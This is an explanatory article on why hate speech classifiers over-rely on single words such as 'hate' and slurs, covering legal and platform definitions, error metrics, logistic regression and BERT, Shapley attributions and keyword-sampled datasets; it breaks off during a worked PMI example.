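# Keyword sensitivity in hate speech classifiers: false alarms on expressions of dislike and missed hate without slurs

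## What a hate speech classifier has to tell apart

A hate speech classifier is a program that estimates whether a text, such as a social media post or news comment, is hateful. Online platforms use these programs because people post far more than human moderators can read. Most classifiers give each text a score, and the platform removes texts with high enough scores, hides them or sends them to a moderator. Many classifiers show keyword sensitivity, meaning that particular words tend to determine the output regardless of what the sentence means. A classifier with this fault may flag "I hate Mondays" because of the word "hate", and miss a polite sentence that calls the followers of a whole religion dishonest.

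### Hate speech, toxicity and dislike

Research on classifiers usually treats hate speech as abuse with a particular kind of target. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a collection of test sentences for classifiers, defines it as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people for belonging to one. Members of a protected group share a trait from a list that broadly follows equality law in Britain, the United States and the European Union: age, disability, gender identity, familial status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. To count as hate speech, a text must both be abusive and have such a target. "You make me sick", shouted at one person in a quarrel, is abuse but doesn't concern a protected trait. "Artists are parasites to our society" attacks a group, but a profession is not a protected group. "I live with two [group]" names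 a protected group without abusing anybody.

Toxicity is a wider category than hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, quotes a common definition of a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Swearing at a referee fits that definition but is not hate speech. Offensive language overlaps with much of toxicity and includes crude jokes, profanity and insults, whoever the target is. *Detecting Hate Speech with GPT-3* (2021), an early trial of a large language model on this task, lists separating offensive language from hate speech as one of the field's standing problems. Plain dislike is even further from hate speech, since a sentence like "I really can't stand cauliflower", from HateCheck, is not even rude.

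If a platform buys a program that scores toxicity and uses it to find hate speech, the program will flag a lot of swearing that isn't hate speech, because its makers meant it to count swearing as toxic.

Hate speech can be explicit, using slurs, threats or open insults, or implicit, using stereotype, insinuation, irony or argument without slurs or open insults. Hartmann and colleagues point out that implicit hate can do as much damage as explicit hate and often escapes detection because it lacks distinctive words.

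### Definitions in law, on platforms and in datasets

No single definition of hate speech is accepted everywhere. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition that covers any pejorative or discriminatory language about people because of who they are, and adds that this is broader than the incitement that international human rights law prohibits. The Council of Europe's *Combat Hate Speech* also defines it broadly, including expression that spreads or justifies discrimination.

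Criminal law tends to be narrower. The Council of the European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred against groups defined by race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. The list omits sex, disability and sexual orientation, though member states may add other groups in their own law. The Parliament of Canada's *Combatting Hate Act* (2026) added a definition of hatred to the country's criminal code as "an emotion of an intense and extreme nature" clearly associated with vilification and detestation. Under the Act, a statement does not promote hatred solely because it discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends. The definition follows existing Supreme Court rulings, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Canada’s stronger hate crime protections become law* (2026), and took effect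 on 18 July 2026.

The United States has no such offence, and most of what people would call hate speech is lawful there, as the free-speech organisation FIRE explains in *Is Hate Speech Legal?* The 2017 Supreme Court case *Matal v. Tam* concerned a reclaimed slur, meaning one that members of the insulted group use without hostility. First Amendment Watch recounts how an Asian-American rock band took a slur as its name to make the word less hurtful. The trademark office refused to register the name, citing a law against disparaging marks, and the Court held that this law discriminated by viewpoint.

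Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which governs Facebook, Instagram and Threads, forbids direct attacks on people, as opposed to concepts or institutions, on the basis of protected characteristics. A tirade against a religion may therefore be allowed when the same tirade against its believers would not be, even though the two can differ by only a couple of letters. The policy also allows users to repeat a slur to condemn it, or to apply one to themselves, if the intention is clear. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* standard for advertisers bars slurs in any context, so a program that matched words against a good list could enforce it fairly well. Enforcing the policy for ordinary posts also requires judging whom a post attacks and why it uses a slur, which a word list cannot do.

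Such rules also change. Meta's public policy used to list "I hate", "I despise" and "I can't stand", directed at a protected group, among the expressions of contempt it would remove. The company rewrote the section on 7 January 2025, as Schneider recorded in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (2025), and those phrases no longer appear, although the policy still has a general rule against expressions of contempt. The Independent's *Facebook lifts restrictions on calling women ‘property’ and transgender people ‘freaks’* notes that the public text only summarises the detailed rules that moderators follow, so posts using the deleted phrases may still be removed.

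Datasets are the third source of definitions, and the most direct one for a classifier, since most classifiers learn from posts that people have already labelled. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 such datasets. The creators gave no definition for 23, borrowed an earlier one for 71, and wrote their own for 41. Some datasets label posts only as hateful or harmless, while others sort them into a hierarchy of types, though nearly all of the hierarchies start with a yes-or-no question. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) repeats an earlier finding that datasets each "provide their own flavor of hate speech".

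A borrowed definition may not match local law. Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 493 definitions from laws, platforms, research papers, dictionaries and Wikipedia. In one dataset they describe, of tweets in Levantine Arabic, the definition covers gender and sexual orientation, neither of which appears in the legal definitions they found for Syria, Jordan or Israel. The same post can therefore be hateful under one definition and harmless under another. Röttger and colleagues, for example, label "I hate [group]" hateful, while under the Canadian statute a prosecutor would have to show that the speaker wilfully promoted hatred. So some of what researchers record as classifier error is a disagreement about what counts as hate speech.

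Vague definitions can explain only some of a classifier's errors. None of these definitions covers a complaint about Mondays, for example. Röttger and colleagues wrote 3,901 short test sentences and gave each one to five trained annotators. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label for all but 22 sentences. This shows that many cases are clear, and that a vague definition does not excuse a classifier's errors on them. It does not show that people agree about hate speech in general, because the test left out humour and other contested material.

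### Wording and meaning

The clear cases differ in whether the text contains hostile wording, such as a slur or the verb "hate", and in whether it expresses hostility towards a protected group.

| | Hateful meaning | No hateful meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile wording** | "I hate [group]." | "I hate Mondays." |
| **No hostile wording** | "[Group] are charming, but I would not leave one alone with the cash box." | "My neighbours are [group]." |

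The simplest classifier flags every text that contains a word from a list of hostile words. It flags both sentences in the top row and passes both in the bottom row. It labels "I hate [group]" and the remark about the neighbours correctly. The complaint about Mondays becomes a false positive (or false alarm), a harmless text labelled hateful. The sentence about the cash box becomes a false negative (or miss), a hateful text labelled harmless.

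Adding words to the list does not fix the rule. If the list also includes group names, the neutral words for protected groups, the rule catches the cash-box sentence, but it also flags the remark about the neighbours and still flags the one about Mondays. Since it flags "I hate [group]" too, it now flags all four sentences in the table and no longer separates hateful from harmless. Adding "charming", "alone" or "cash box" would not help either, because these words are harmless and the insult lies in what the sentence implies about the group's honesty.

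 The words "charming", "alone" and "cash box" are all innocent, and the insult lies in what the sentence implies about honesty.

### Counting the errors

The keyword rule's measured performance depends on how many posts of each kind there are. In an invented set of 1,000 posts, 100 are hateful, of which 60 use hostile wording and 40 are polite stereotypes. Of the 900 harmless posts, 90 are complaints like "I hate Mondays" and 810 are neutral. The rule flags the 60 hateful posts with hostile wording and the 90 complaints, for a total of 150.

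| Measure | What it gives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged posts that are hateful | 60 / 150 = 40% |
| Recall | share of hateful posts that the rule flags | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| False positive rate | share of harmless posts that the rule flags | 90 / 900 = 10% |

Precision and the false positive rate are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. Here the rule flags only one in ten harmless posts, but most of its flags are wrong because harmless posts outnumber hateful ones nine to one. Hate is usually much rarer on real platforms, which lowers precision further. Accuracy, the share of all posts labeled correctly, is a poor measure when hate is rare. In this example, a program that never flagged anything would score 90%, higher than the keyword rule's 87%.

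Unlike this rule, most classifiers give each text a score, often between 0 and 1. The threshold is the score above which a platform treats a text as hateful. Suppose a classifier flags the same 150 posts at a threshold of 0.5, but only 40 hateful posts and 20 harmless ones at 0.8. Precision rises from 40% to 67% and the false positive rate falls to about 2%, but recall drops from 60% to 40%.

A platform cannot fix keyword sensitivity by moving the threshold, because that reduces one kind of error by increasing the other and doesn't change how the classifier ranks posts. If "I hate Mondays" scores 0.7 and the cash-box sentence scores 0.2, any threshold low enough to catch the second will also flag the first.

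### Four kinds of classifier

The oldest systems are word lists. Hatebase, which a Canadian non-profit launched in 2013, searched Twitter for terms that its users had reported, and a second program applied hand-written rules to the surrounding words. Those rules could reach a reasonably definite decision on only about 40% of the tweets, according to The Sentinel Project's *Hatebase* (2022), which also sets out the principle that intent, not vocabulary, makes speech hateful. The organisation later developed a neural network as a replacement. Bag-of-words models learn from labelled posts which words and short phrases tend to go with hate, but they don't represent sentence structure. A model that counts single words cannot tell "bullies hate [group]" from "[group] hate bullies". Fine-tuned transformers are neural networks such as BERT that developers train first on large amounts of general text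 and then on labelled posts, and they represent each word in the context of its neighbours. LLM classifiers, the most recent kind, are large language models that follow a written instruction to label a text, or safety models built from them. Users can include a definition of hate speech in the instruction, and when Korre and colleagues did so with three open models, the labels changed with the definition.

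### Who uses classifiers, and who bears the errors

Large platforms partly or fully automate much of their moderation. Smaller sites can rent a classifier from a company such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which returns scores for each comment they send. Researchers use the same services to measure how much abuse a community produces, and AI developers use them to check what their chatbots write. The Sentinel Project designed Hatebase to help aid organisations and government agencies spot rising hostility in a region before it turned into violence. For them, a false alarm could send scarce staff to the wrong place.

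A false alarm on a platform first harms the person who wrote the post. This is often a member of the group the classifier is meant to protect, because people who face abuse have the most reason to describe it, quote it or reclaim its vocabulary. Röttger and colleagues interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, and several raised the problem of counter-speech (replies that oppose hate). One interviewee said that people quote an abuser to call the abuser out, and "that will get picked up by the system". Hartmann and colleagues cite research in which wrongly removed posts about disability led people to censor themselves and withdraw from platforms.

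When a classifier misses hate speech, the targets keep reading the abuse and may leave the platform. If a group suffers both misses and false alarms, one harm does not offset the other. For example, a gay user may have a post removed because it contains a reclaimed slur, then report a politely worded attack on gay people and find that it stays up.

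## How single words move a classifier's score

### Adding up word weights

Logistic regression on word counts, a type of bag-of-words model, is one of the simplest classifiers that learn from labelled posts. It stores a number, called a weight, for each word in its vocabulary. To score a post, the program adds the weights of the words in it to a constant called the bias, then converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

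p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here p is the score, z is the total, b is the bias, xᵢ is the number of times word i occurs in the post, and wᵢ is that word's weight. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5. The weights depend on the posts the classifier learned from. In the invented example below, b is −2 and the weights are +3 for "hate", +1.5 for [group], −1 for "charming", and 0 for every other word.

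| Sentence | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate [group]." | −2 + 3 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 0.92 |
| "I hate Mondays." | −2 + 3 = 1 | 0.73 |
| "My neighbours are [group]." | −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 | 0.38 |
| "[Group] are charming, but I would not leave one alone with the cash box." | −2 + 1.5 − 1 = −1.5 | 0.18 |
| "They should all go back where they came from." | −2 | 0.12 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the first two sentences and passes the other three. The last one contains no weighted word, so it gets the same score as an empty post. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (2017) reports that an early Twitter classifier mislabelled almost 40% of the hateful tweets, some of them probably because they too contained none of the terms most strongly associated with hate speech.

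A word with a negative weight lowers the score of any sentence it appears in, hateful or not. "Charming" lowers the cash-box sentence's score from 0.38 to 0.18, although the compliment is part of the insult. It would also lower the score of "I hate [group], even the charming ones" from 0.92 to 0.82.

The word "hate" adds 3 to the total in every sentence, which multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by about 20, so the complaint about Mondays scores high. The same kind of model could avoid this error with a higher threshold or different weights. With a threshold of 0.8, it would pass "I hate Mondays" and still flag "I hate [group]". If the bias were instead −4 and "hate" and [group] each had a weight of +2.5, either word alone would give a score of 0.18, and the two together would give 0.73. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would then handle the complaint, the neighbours and the open attack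 correctly, but it would still flag "People who hate [group] frighten me" because that sentence contains both words.

### Why single-word weights fail on negation

Other errors remain whatever the weights and threshold. Consider four short sentences:

- "I hate [group]" is hateful.
- "I don't hate [group]" is harmless.
- "[Group] matter" is harmless.
- "[Group] don't matter" is hateful.

Let t be the total that corresponds to the threshold, so the classifier flags a sentence when its total is above t. The second sentence has the same words as the first plus "don't", so its total is the first one's total plus the weight of "don't". The classifier can flag the first and pass the second only if adding this weight lowers the total from above t to t or below, so the weight must be negative.

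The fourth sentence likewise adds "don't" to the words of the third. For the classifier to pass the third and flag the fourth, adding "don't" must raise the total from t or below to above t, so its weight must be positive. The weight cannot be both negative and positive, so no set of weights labels all four sentences correctly, and more training data cannot fix this.

*Learning from the Worst* (2020), a dataset of posts written to challenge classifiers, includes neutral statements that a group does not have some attribute. These serve mainly as a contrast to hateful statements that also use negation.

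The proof applies to models that add up a separate score for each word. A decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a post, could treat "don't" differently depending on whether "hate" is also present. But a tree that uses only word counts still cannot distinguish sentences that contain the same words the same number of times, such as "I don't hate [group], I hate bullies" and "I don't hate bullies, I hate [group]".

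### What two-word features can and cannot repair

Developers can also give weights to pairs of neighbouring words. Suppose the pair "don't hate" gets −4, "don't matter" gets +3, and the original invented weights stay the same. "I don't hate [group]" now scores 0.18 and "[Group] don't matter" scores 0.92, so the classifier labels all four sentences correctly.

The idea comes from older work on sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is favourable. *N-gram-Based Low-Dimensional Representation for Document Classification* (2014) gives the example of "not good", which a classifier can use as a sign of a negative review, while the separate words would probably mislead it. In *Baselines and bigrams*, Wang and Manning (2012) found that adding word pairs consistently improved results on sentiment tasks.

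Pairs help only when the words that matter are next to each other. In "I don't think I could ever hate [group]", four words separate "don't" from "hate", so the pair "don't hate" never occurs. Longer phrases would cover more cases, but the number of possible features grows very fast with phrase length. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million ordered pairs and a trillion triples, and most of them will never appear in the training posts.

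*Thumbs up?*, an early study of film reviews, handled distant negation differently, by tagging every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark. The "hate" in the sentence above would then become a separate feature, roughly "not-hate", with its own weight. But this method would also wrongly mark "hate" as negated in "I don't care who knows that I hate [group]". Removing the tags made the study's results only slightly worse on average. That may be weak evidence about hate speech, since a film review has many other words that reveal the writer's opinion and a short post may have none.

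Counting word pairs does not distinguish the two sentences about bullies either. If pairs do not cross the comma, each sentence contains "I don't", "don't hate", "I hate", "hate [group]" and "hate bullies" once. A model that counts only words and pairs therefore gives both sentences the same score, even though the writer hates a different group in each.

### How attention lets context change a word's effect

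A fine-tuned transformer starts by turning each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention replaces every vector with a mixture of the vectors in the sentence. In simplified form, the new vector for word i is

yᵢ = Aᵢ₁Vx₁ + Aᵢ₂Vx₂ + …

where xⱼ is the vector of word j, V is a learned matrix, and Aᵢⱼ determines how much word i takes from word j. The model computes the values of A afresh for each sentence from the words in it. After several layers, the vector for "hate" in "I don't hate [group]" can therefore differ from the vector for "hate" in "I hate [group]".

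Many hate speech studies use BERT, a transformer that places a marker at the start of the sentence and uses attention to gather information from the words into the marker's vector. A final step computes a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector, much as logistic regression does with word counts, but these numbers can reflect combinations of words.

A transformer can in effect add a term to the earlier formula that applies only when "don't" and "hate" occur in the right relation, and another for "don't" and "matter". This removes the contradiction in the proof. The words do not have to be next to each other. Because the model represents similar words with similar vectors, what it learns about "don't hate" can also carry over to "don't despise".

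In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) showed that a simplified transformer with n layers, in which the values of A are fixed after training, can capture interactions among up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 words. One layer can capture interactions among up to two words, two layers up to three, and three layers up to five.

A model that can represent combinations of words may still rely mostly on single words, because these are often easier to learn and already give good results in training. Suppose that 95% of the training posts containing "hate" are hateful. If a model gives all of these posts a score of 0.5, its average training loss on them, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is about 0.69. A score of 0.95 lowers the loss to about 0.20. Relying on the word alone therefore removes about 71% of the loss, and learning which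 uses of "hate" are harmless can remove at most the remaining 29%.

Rende and colleagues also found that transformers learn simple patterns first. They trained a small BERT-like model to fill in missing words in Wikipedia text, and tested it during training on artificial texts that kept only interactions among limited numbers of words. For about the first 20 passes through the training data, the model did about equally well on all of these texts. It stopped improving on the texts with only simple interactions after about 60 passes, but continued to improve on those with complex interactions. The experiment did not involve hate speech, and a developer who fine-tunes BERT starts with a model that has already learned a lot about context. Still, the experiment gives some reason to expect a classifier to learn word rules before subtler ones.

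### Measuring influence by deleting or swapping words

Researchers can read a word's influence directly from the weights of a logistic regression model, but not from those of a transformer. With a transformer, they change the input and observe the score, or use the model's internal calculations to estimate the effect of such a change. These estimates are called attributions.

The simplest way to measure a word's effect on the score is to delete the word. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) defines a word's importance as the model's confidence in its original label minus its confidence in that label after the word is deleted. With the invented weights, deleting "hate" from "I hate [group]" lowers the score from 0.924 to 0.378, so its importance is 0.546. Deleting [group] instead lowers the score to 0.731, so its importance is 0.193.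 Measuring every word in a sentence of n words takes n extra runs of the model. Feng and colleagues used a faster approximation based on the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each word's vector.

Deleting a single word can underestimate its influence when another word in the post has a similar effect on the score. Suppose a post contains two slurs, each with a weight of +6, and the bias is −2. Deleting one slur lowers the score only from nearly 1.00 to 0.98, so each looks unimportant, but deleting both lowers it to 0.12.

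Deleting words also produces unnatural sentences, and models can be very confident about those. Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the least important word from questions in a reading test, as long as the model kept giving the same answer. One question about how the inventor Tesla spent an investor's money shrank to the single word "did", and the model's confidence in its answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People scored 32 on the shortened questions and 81 on the full ones. Removing a single word could also turn another word from the most important into the least important. These tests did not use hate speech classifiers, but deleting words from a post creates unnatural text in the same way.

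In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) report that a toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 98% and "Some people are straight" a score of 2%. Only the group name differs between the two sentences, so it accounts for the whole difference in score. To measure the effect over many comments, the researchers swapped pairs of group names and averaged the size of the change in score.

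A swap is a fair test only when it should not change the label. Garg and colleagues give "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" as a counterexample, since people often use the first as an insult and not the second. They focused on harmless comments, where they argue such cases are less common. Swaps also measure only the difference between two words' effects on the score. If both group names raise the score by the same amount, swapping them leaves it unchanged, even when the classifier flags harmless sentences containing either one.

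### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to a model's inputs in a framework called SHAP. For text, the words are the players and the score is the payoff. The method starts with no words, adds them back one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. Because the change can depend on which words are already there, it averages over every possible order:

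φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the Shapley value of word i, n is the number of words, and v(S) is the score when only the words in the set S are present. The sum covers every set S that leaves out word i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of words in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the n words in which exactly the words in S come before word i.

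In the invented model, the word "I" in "I hate [group]" has no weight, which leaves two words and two possible orders. The score is 0.119 with neither word, 0.731 with only "hate", 0.378 with only [group], and 0.924 with both.

| Order | Change from "hate" | Change from [group] |
|---|---|---|
| "hate" first | 0.731 − 0.119 = 0.612 | 0.924 − 0.731 = 0.193 |
| [group] first | 0.924 − 0.378 = 0.546 | 0.378 − 0.119 = 0.259 |
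| Average (Shapley value) | 0.579 | 0.226 |

The two Shapley values add up to 0.805, the difference between the full sentence's score and the score with neither word. The two deletion results add up to only 0.739. Shapley values also handle the post containing two slurs better, giving each slur 0.44. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions from each input, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The contributions must add up to the score, an absent input must contribute nothing, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more.

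*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that Shapley values sometimes pointed to a single swear word or piece of political jargon in harmless comments that a model had labelled toxic. *An Explainable System for Offensive Content Detection in Nastaliq Urdu* (2026) describes an offensive comment in which the Urdu word for "thief" had a Shapley value of 0.52 and the word for "is" had 0.51. The study suggests that the model responds partly to the general wording of offensive comments. That is plausible, but removing "is" also breaks the grammar, so some of the effect may come from the Shapley method itself. Hartmann and colleagues used both word swaps and Shapley values in their audit of commercial services.

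### Limits of attribution

Calculating a word's Shapley value requires deciding what it means for the word to be absent. The program can delete the word, replace it with a neutral marker, or average the score over words that might have stood in its place. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) describes several methods that make different choices but all use the Shapley name. The choice changes the result even for logistic regression. If absence means a count of zero, one occurrence of "hate" contributes its full weight of 3 to the total. If absence means the word's average count across posts, and "hate" occurs once in every tenth post, the contribution is 3 × (1 − 0.1) = 2.7.

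*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes drawbacks to both ways of filling the gaps. If the program ignores the remaining words, it tests the model on sentences unlike any it has learned from. If it chooses words that fit the context, it also needs a good model of language, and a word can receive credit just because it tends to occur with an influential one. The paper also shows that adding a duplicate of one input can change the Shapley values of the other inputs, even though the model's predictions stay the same.

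Exact calculation is also expensive. A sentence of 20 words has 1,048,576 subsets, so programs usually estimate the values from a sample.

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that researchers should state theirs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, an input that is irrelevant to a prediction can get a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. An input is irrelevant in this sense if it appears in none of the shortest rules that would guarantee the prediction. The proof does not show how common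 such cases are in text classifiers.

A large attribution for a word does not prove that the classifier ignores context. For example, one classifier might give every sentence 0.1 unless "hate" and [group] occur together, in which case it gives 0.9. Another might start at 0.1 and add 0.4 for each of the two words. Both give "I hate [group]" a score of 0.9, and each word has a Shapley value of 0.4 in both. But the first classifier gives "I hate Mondays" 0.1 and the second gives it 0.5. Telling them apart requires testing the same word in harmless sentences.

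Some researchers inspect the attention values inside a transformer instead. In one example from *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a BERT classifier gave its highest attention to "you", "go" and "back". After training that also used the words human annotators had marked as decisive, the classifier gave most of its attention to "hate" and "all". However, attention values describe how the model mixes information, and a word with a high value may have little effect on the final score.

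Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested whether a large attribution to a group name predicted a large change in score when they replaced that name with another. They applied 16 variants of common attribution methods to classifiers of online comments. Deletion worked best for BERT, and methods based on the size of the gradient worked best for Qwen3-4B, a small large language model. Attributions were less useful for choosing the fairest of several classifiers, and measuring the effect of swaps directly worked better. Prompting Qwen3-4B to judge whether its own predictions relied on bias worked very poorly. It labeled only 86 of 4,000 predictions as biased, and swaps had less effect on those than on the rest.

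In the same study, swapping group names changed BERT's confidence in its original label by an average of about 3 percentage points for race and about 1 for gender and religion, far less than the 96 points in Garg and colleagues' example. The classifiers and comments differ, but sentence length may also contribute to the gap, because a longer comment gives the model more evidence besides the group name than a four-word sentence does. The average can also be small even when the model's confidence changes greatly for a few posts.

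### Bag-of-words models and transformers on the same posts

If transformers use context well, they should raise fewer false alarms than bag-of-words models trained on the same posts. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) tested this with logistic regression and BERT. They trained both on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and separately on 7,896 sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They measured how well each classifier found hate in other posts from the same site.

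They also ran the classifiers on New York Times articles that contained group names. They assumed the articles contained nothing hateful outside quotations, so they counted every flag as a false alarm. In the table, F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with a maximum of 100.

| Training posts | Classifier | F1 on posts from the same site | News articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
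| Gab | Bag-of-words | 59.6 | 24.4% |
| Gab | BERT | 67.9 | 22.2% |
| Stormfront | Bag-of-words | 45.2 | 33.2% |
| Stormfront | BERT | 55.4 | 7.7% |

BERT was better than the bag-of-words model at finding hate on both sites. It also raised far fewer false alarms on news articles when trained on Stormfront, but when trained on Gab it flagged almost as many. The gap of about 2 points after Gab training is smaller than the usual variation between BERT's ten training runs. So a classifier can be much better at its main task and still be about as likely to flag a news article that mentions a group. The comparison does not isolate the effect of attention, because BERT had already learned from a large amount of general text.

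Kennedy and colleagues then removed a list of group names from the training and test texts and retrained the classifiers. The share of articles wrongly flagged fell to about 10% for both classifiers trained on Gab, which suggests the names accounted for more than half of their false alarms. F1 fell by 6 points for the bag-of-words model and 4 for BERT, so the names had also helped the classifiers find real hate. For BERT trained on Stormfront, removing the names barely changed the false alarms.

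An attribution method that averages the effect of hiding a word across many possible contexts gave similar results for the Gab-trained BERT. The 20 words it ranked as most influential included many slurs, but also "jews", "muslim", "islam", "mosques" and "mexican". BERT splits uncommon words into pieces, and "nitrous" probably made the list because it shares its first piece with a slur.

Later comparisons also found that transformers are more accurate than older models but share some of their weaknesses. *InvestiHate* (Wachspress, 2025) used Twitter posts to compare BERT, logistic regression and a support vector machine, which can also work from word features. BERT was the most accurate, at 82%, but all three had difficulty separating hate speech from offensive language and did worse on text unlike their training data. *Language, Identity, and Bias* (Dees, 2025) tested a support vector machine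 that used weighted word counts, an older type of neural network, and a smaller version of BERT. All of them performed poorly on tweets in African American English, where reclaimed slurs are common.

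## How training data tie words to the hateful label

The weights in the earlier examples were invented. A real classifier gets its weights from labelled posts, so a word's influence depends largely on which posts researchers collected and how annotators labelled them.

### Searching for rare posts

Hate speech is so rare that a random sample must be very large to include much of it. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) took 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries. On average, their annotators judged 0.7% of the tweets hateful. At that rate, a team would have to label about 143,000 posts to find 1,000 hateful ones, or make about 430,000 judgements with three annotators per post, as in this study. The 20,000 tweets from Kenya included only 31 hateful ones.

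Most researchers therefore look for posts that are likely to be hateful. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 73 used keyword sampling, which means collecting posts that contain chosen words or hashtags. Some researchers collected posts from pages that attract abuse (26 datasets) or from particular users (25), and 47 datasets combined several methods.

The keywords often come from a hate lexicon, a list of words and phrases that people use to express hate. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) calls Hatebase the most popular one and says it covers 95 languages. The same overview says lexicons are appealing because they are easy to use and anyone can see which word caused a match.

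Lexicons contain many words that are usually harmless. In *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025) merged six lists totalling 16,376 entries. After they removed duplicates, words from other languages and words whose meaning depends heavily on context, 749 were left. One entry they describe is "India", which Hatebase listed as a slur although people nearly always use it as the name of a country.

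A search for slurs cannot return the sentence about the cash box, because that sentence contains no slur. No matter how carefully annotators label the search results, a classifier trained on them will have few examples of implicit hate to learn from.

### What a search with Hatebase returned

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues describe one such search in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*. They searched Twitter for Hatebase terms and downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 users they found, a total of 85.4 million tweets. From these they drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets containing a Hatebase term. At least three crowdworkers labelled each tweet, and 24,802 received a majority label.

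| Label | Majority of annotators | All annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 5% | 1.3% |
| Offensive but not hateful | 76% | 53% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% |

Every tweet in the sample contained a listed term, so a rule that flagged all of them would have a precision of about 5%. Some terms, such as "bird" and "charlie", rarely have anything to do with hate. Davidson and colleagues recommend that anyone who must use a lexicon choose a smaller, more precise one.

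Later papers sometimes misreport these figures. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) cites the study for false positive rates as high as 76%, but 76% is the share of tweets that annotators labelled offensive but not hateful. The sample cannot be used to calculate the lexicon's false positive rate because it contains no harmless tweets without a listed term.

The researchers trained a logistic regression model on these tweets. Its overall precision was 0.91, but its precision on the hate label was 0.44, so more than half of the tweets it labelled hateful were not. The overall figure was high mainly because most of the tweets were offensive and the model classified those well.

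In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) later checked the published tweets against a list of 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words. Only 22 of the 1,430 hateful tweets contained none of these words, which gives a classifier very few examples for learning to recognize hate without them.

### Labelling posts out of context

Annotators often see a post without the conversation around it. Tonneau and colleagues looked at tweets that their annotators had labelled neutral but classifiers had scored highly for hate. They found many replies that might have been hateful, but they could not tell from the text alone.

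An annotator who lacks context or is in a hurry may judge a text by its individual words. Davidson and colleagues told their annotators that an offensive word alone does not make a tweet hateful. Even so, annotators labelled as hateful a tweet in which someone asked why nobody was boycotting a sports team whose name is a slur. The researchers suspect that annotators skimmed such tweets and picked out words that looked hateful. Annotators who don't know a dialect can make similar mistakes.

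Annotators' instructions seem to affect how they label slurs. Yin and Zubiaga compared Davidson's tweets with a larger Twitter dataset by Founta and colleagues, whose annotators started with only brief definitions. Founta's annotators labelled one tweet containing a reclaimed slur as hateful, while Davidson's annotators consistently labelled similar uses as offensive.

Combining annotators' judgements can hide such errors. Researchers settled disagreements by simple majority in 48 of the datasets surveyed by Wang and colleagues. If two of three annotators label a post hateful because it contains a slur, and the third notices that the writer is quoting the slur, the post is still labelled hateful. For nine datasets, researchers discarded posts on which annotators disagreed, which may remove many of the posts where context matters most.

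### Pointwise mutual information

Once the posts have labels, researchers can measure how strongly a word goes with the hateful label. A common measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(w, hate) = log₂ [ P(w, hate) / (P(w) P(hate)) ]

P(w, hate) is the share of all posts that contain the word w and have the hateful label. P(w) is the share that contain the word, and P(hate) is the share that have the label. If the word and the label were unrelated, P(w, hate) would equal P(w) × P(hate), and PMI would be 0.

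Suppose a dataset has 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are hateful. A word occurs in 200 posts, and 150 of those are hateful. Then P(w, hate) is 0.015, P(w) is 0.02 and P(hate) is 0.1, so

PMI = log₂ [ 0.015 / (0.02 × 0.1) ] = log₂ 7.5 ≈ 2.9

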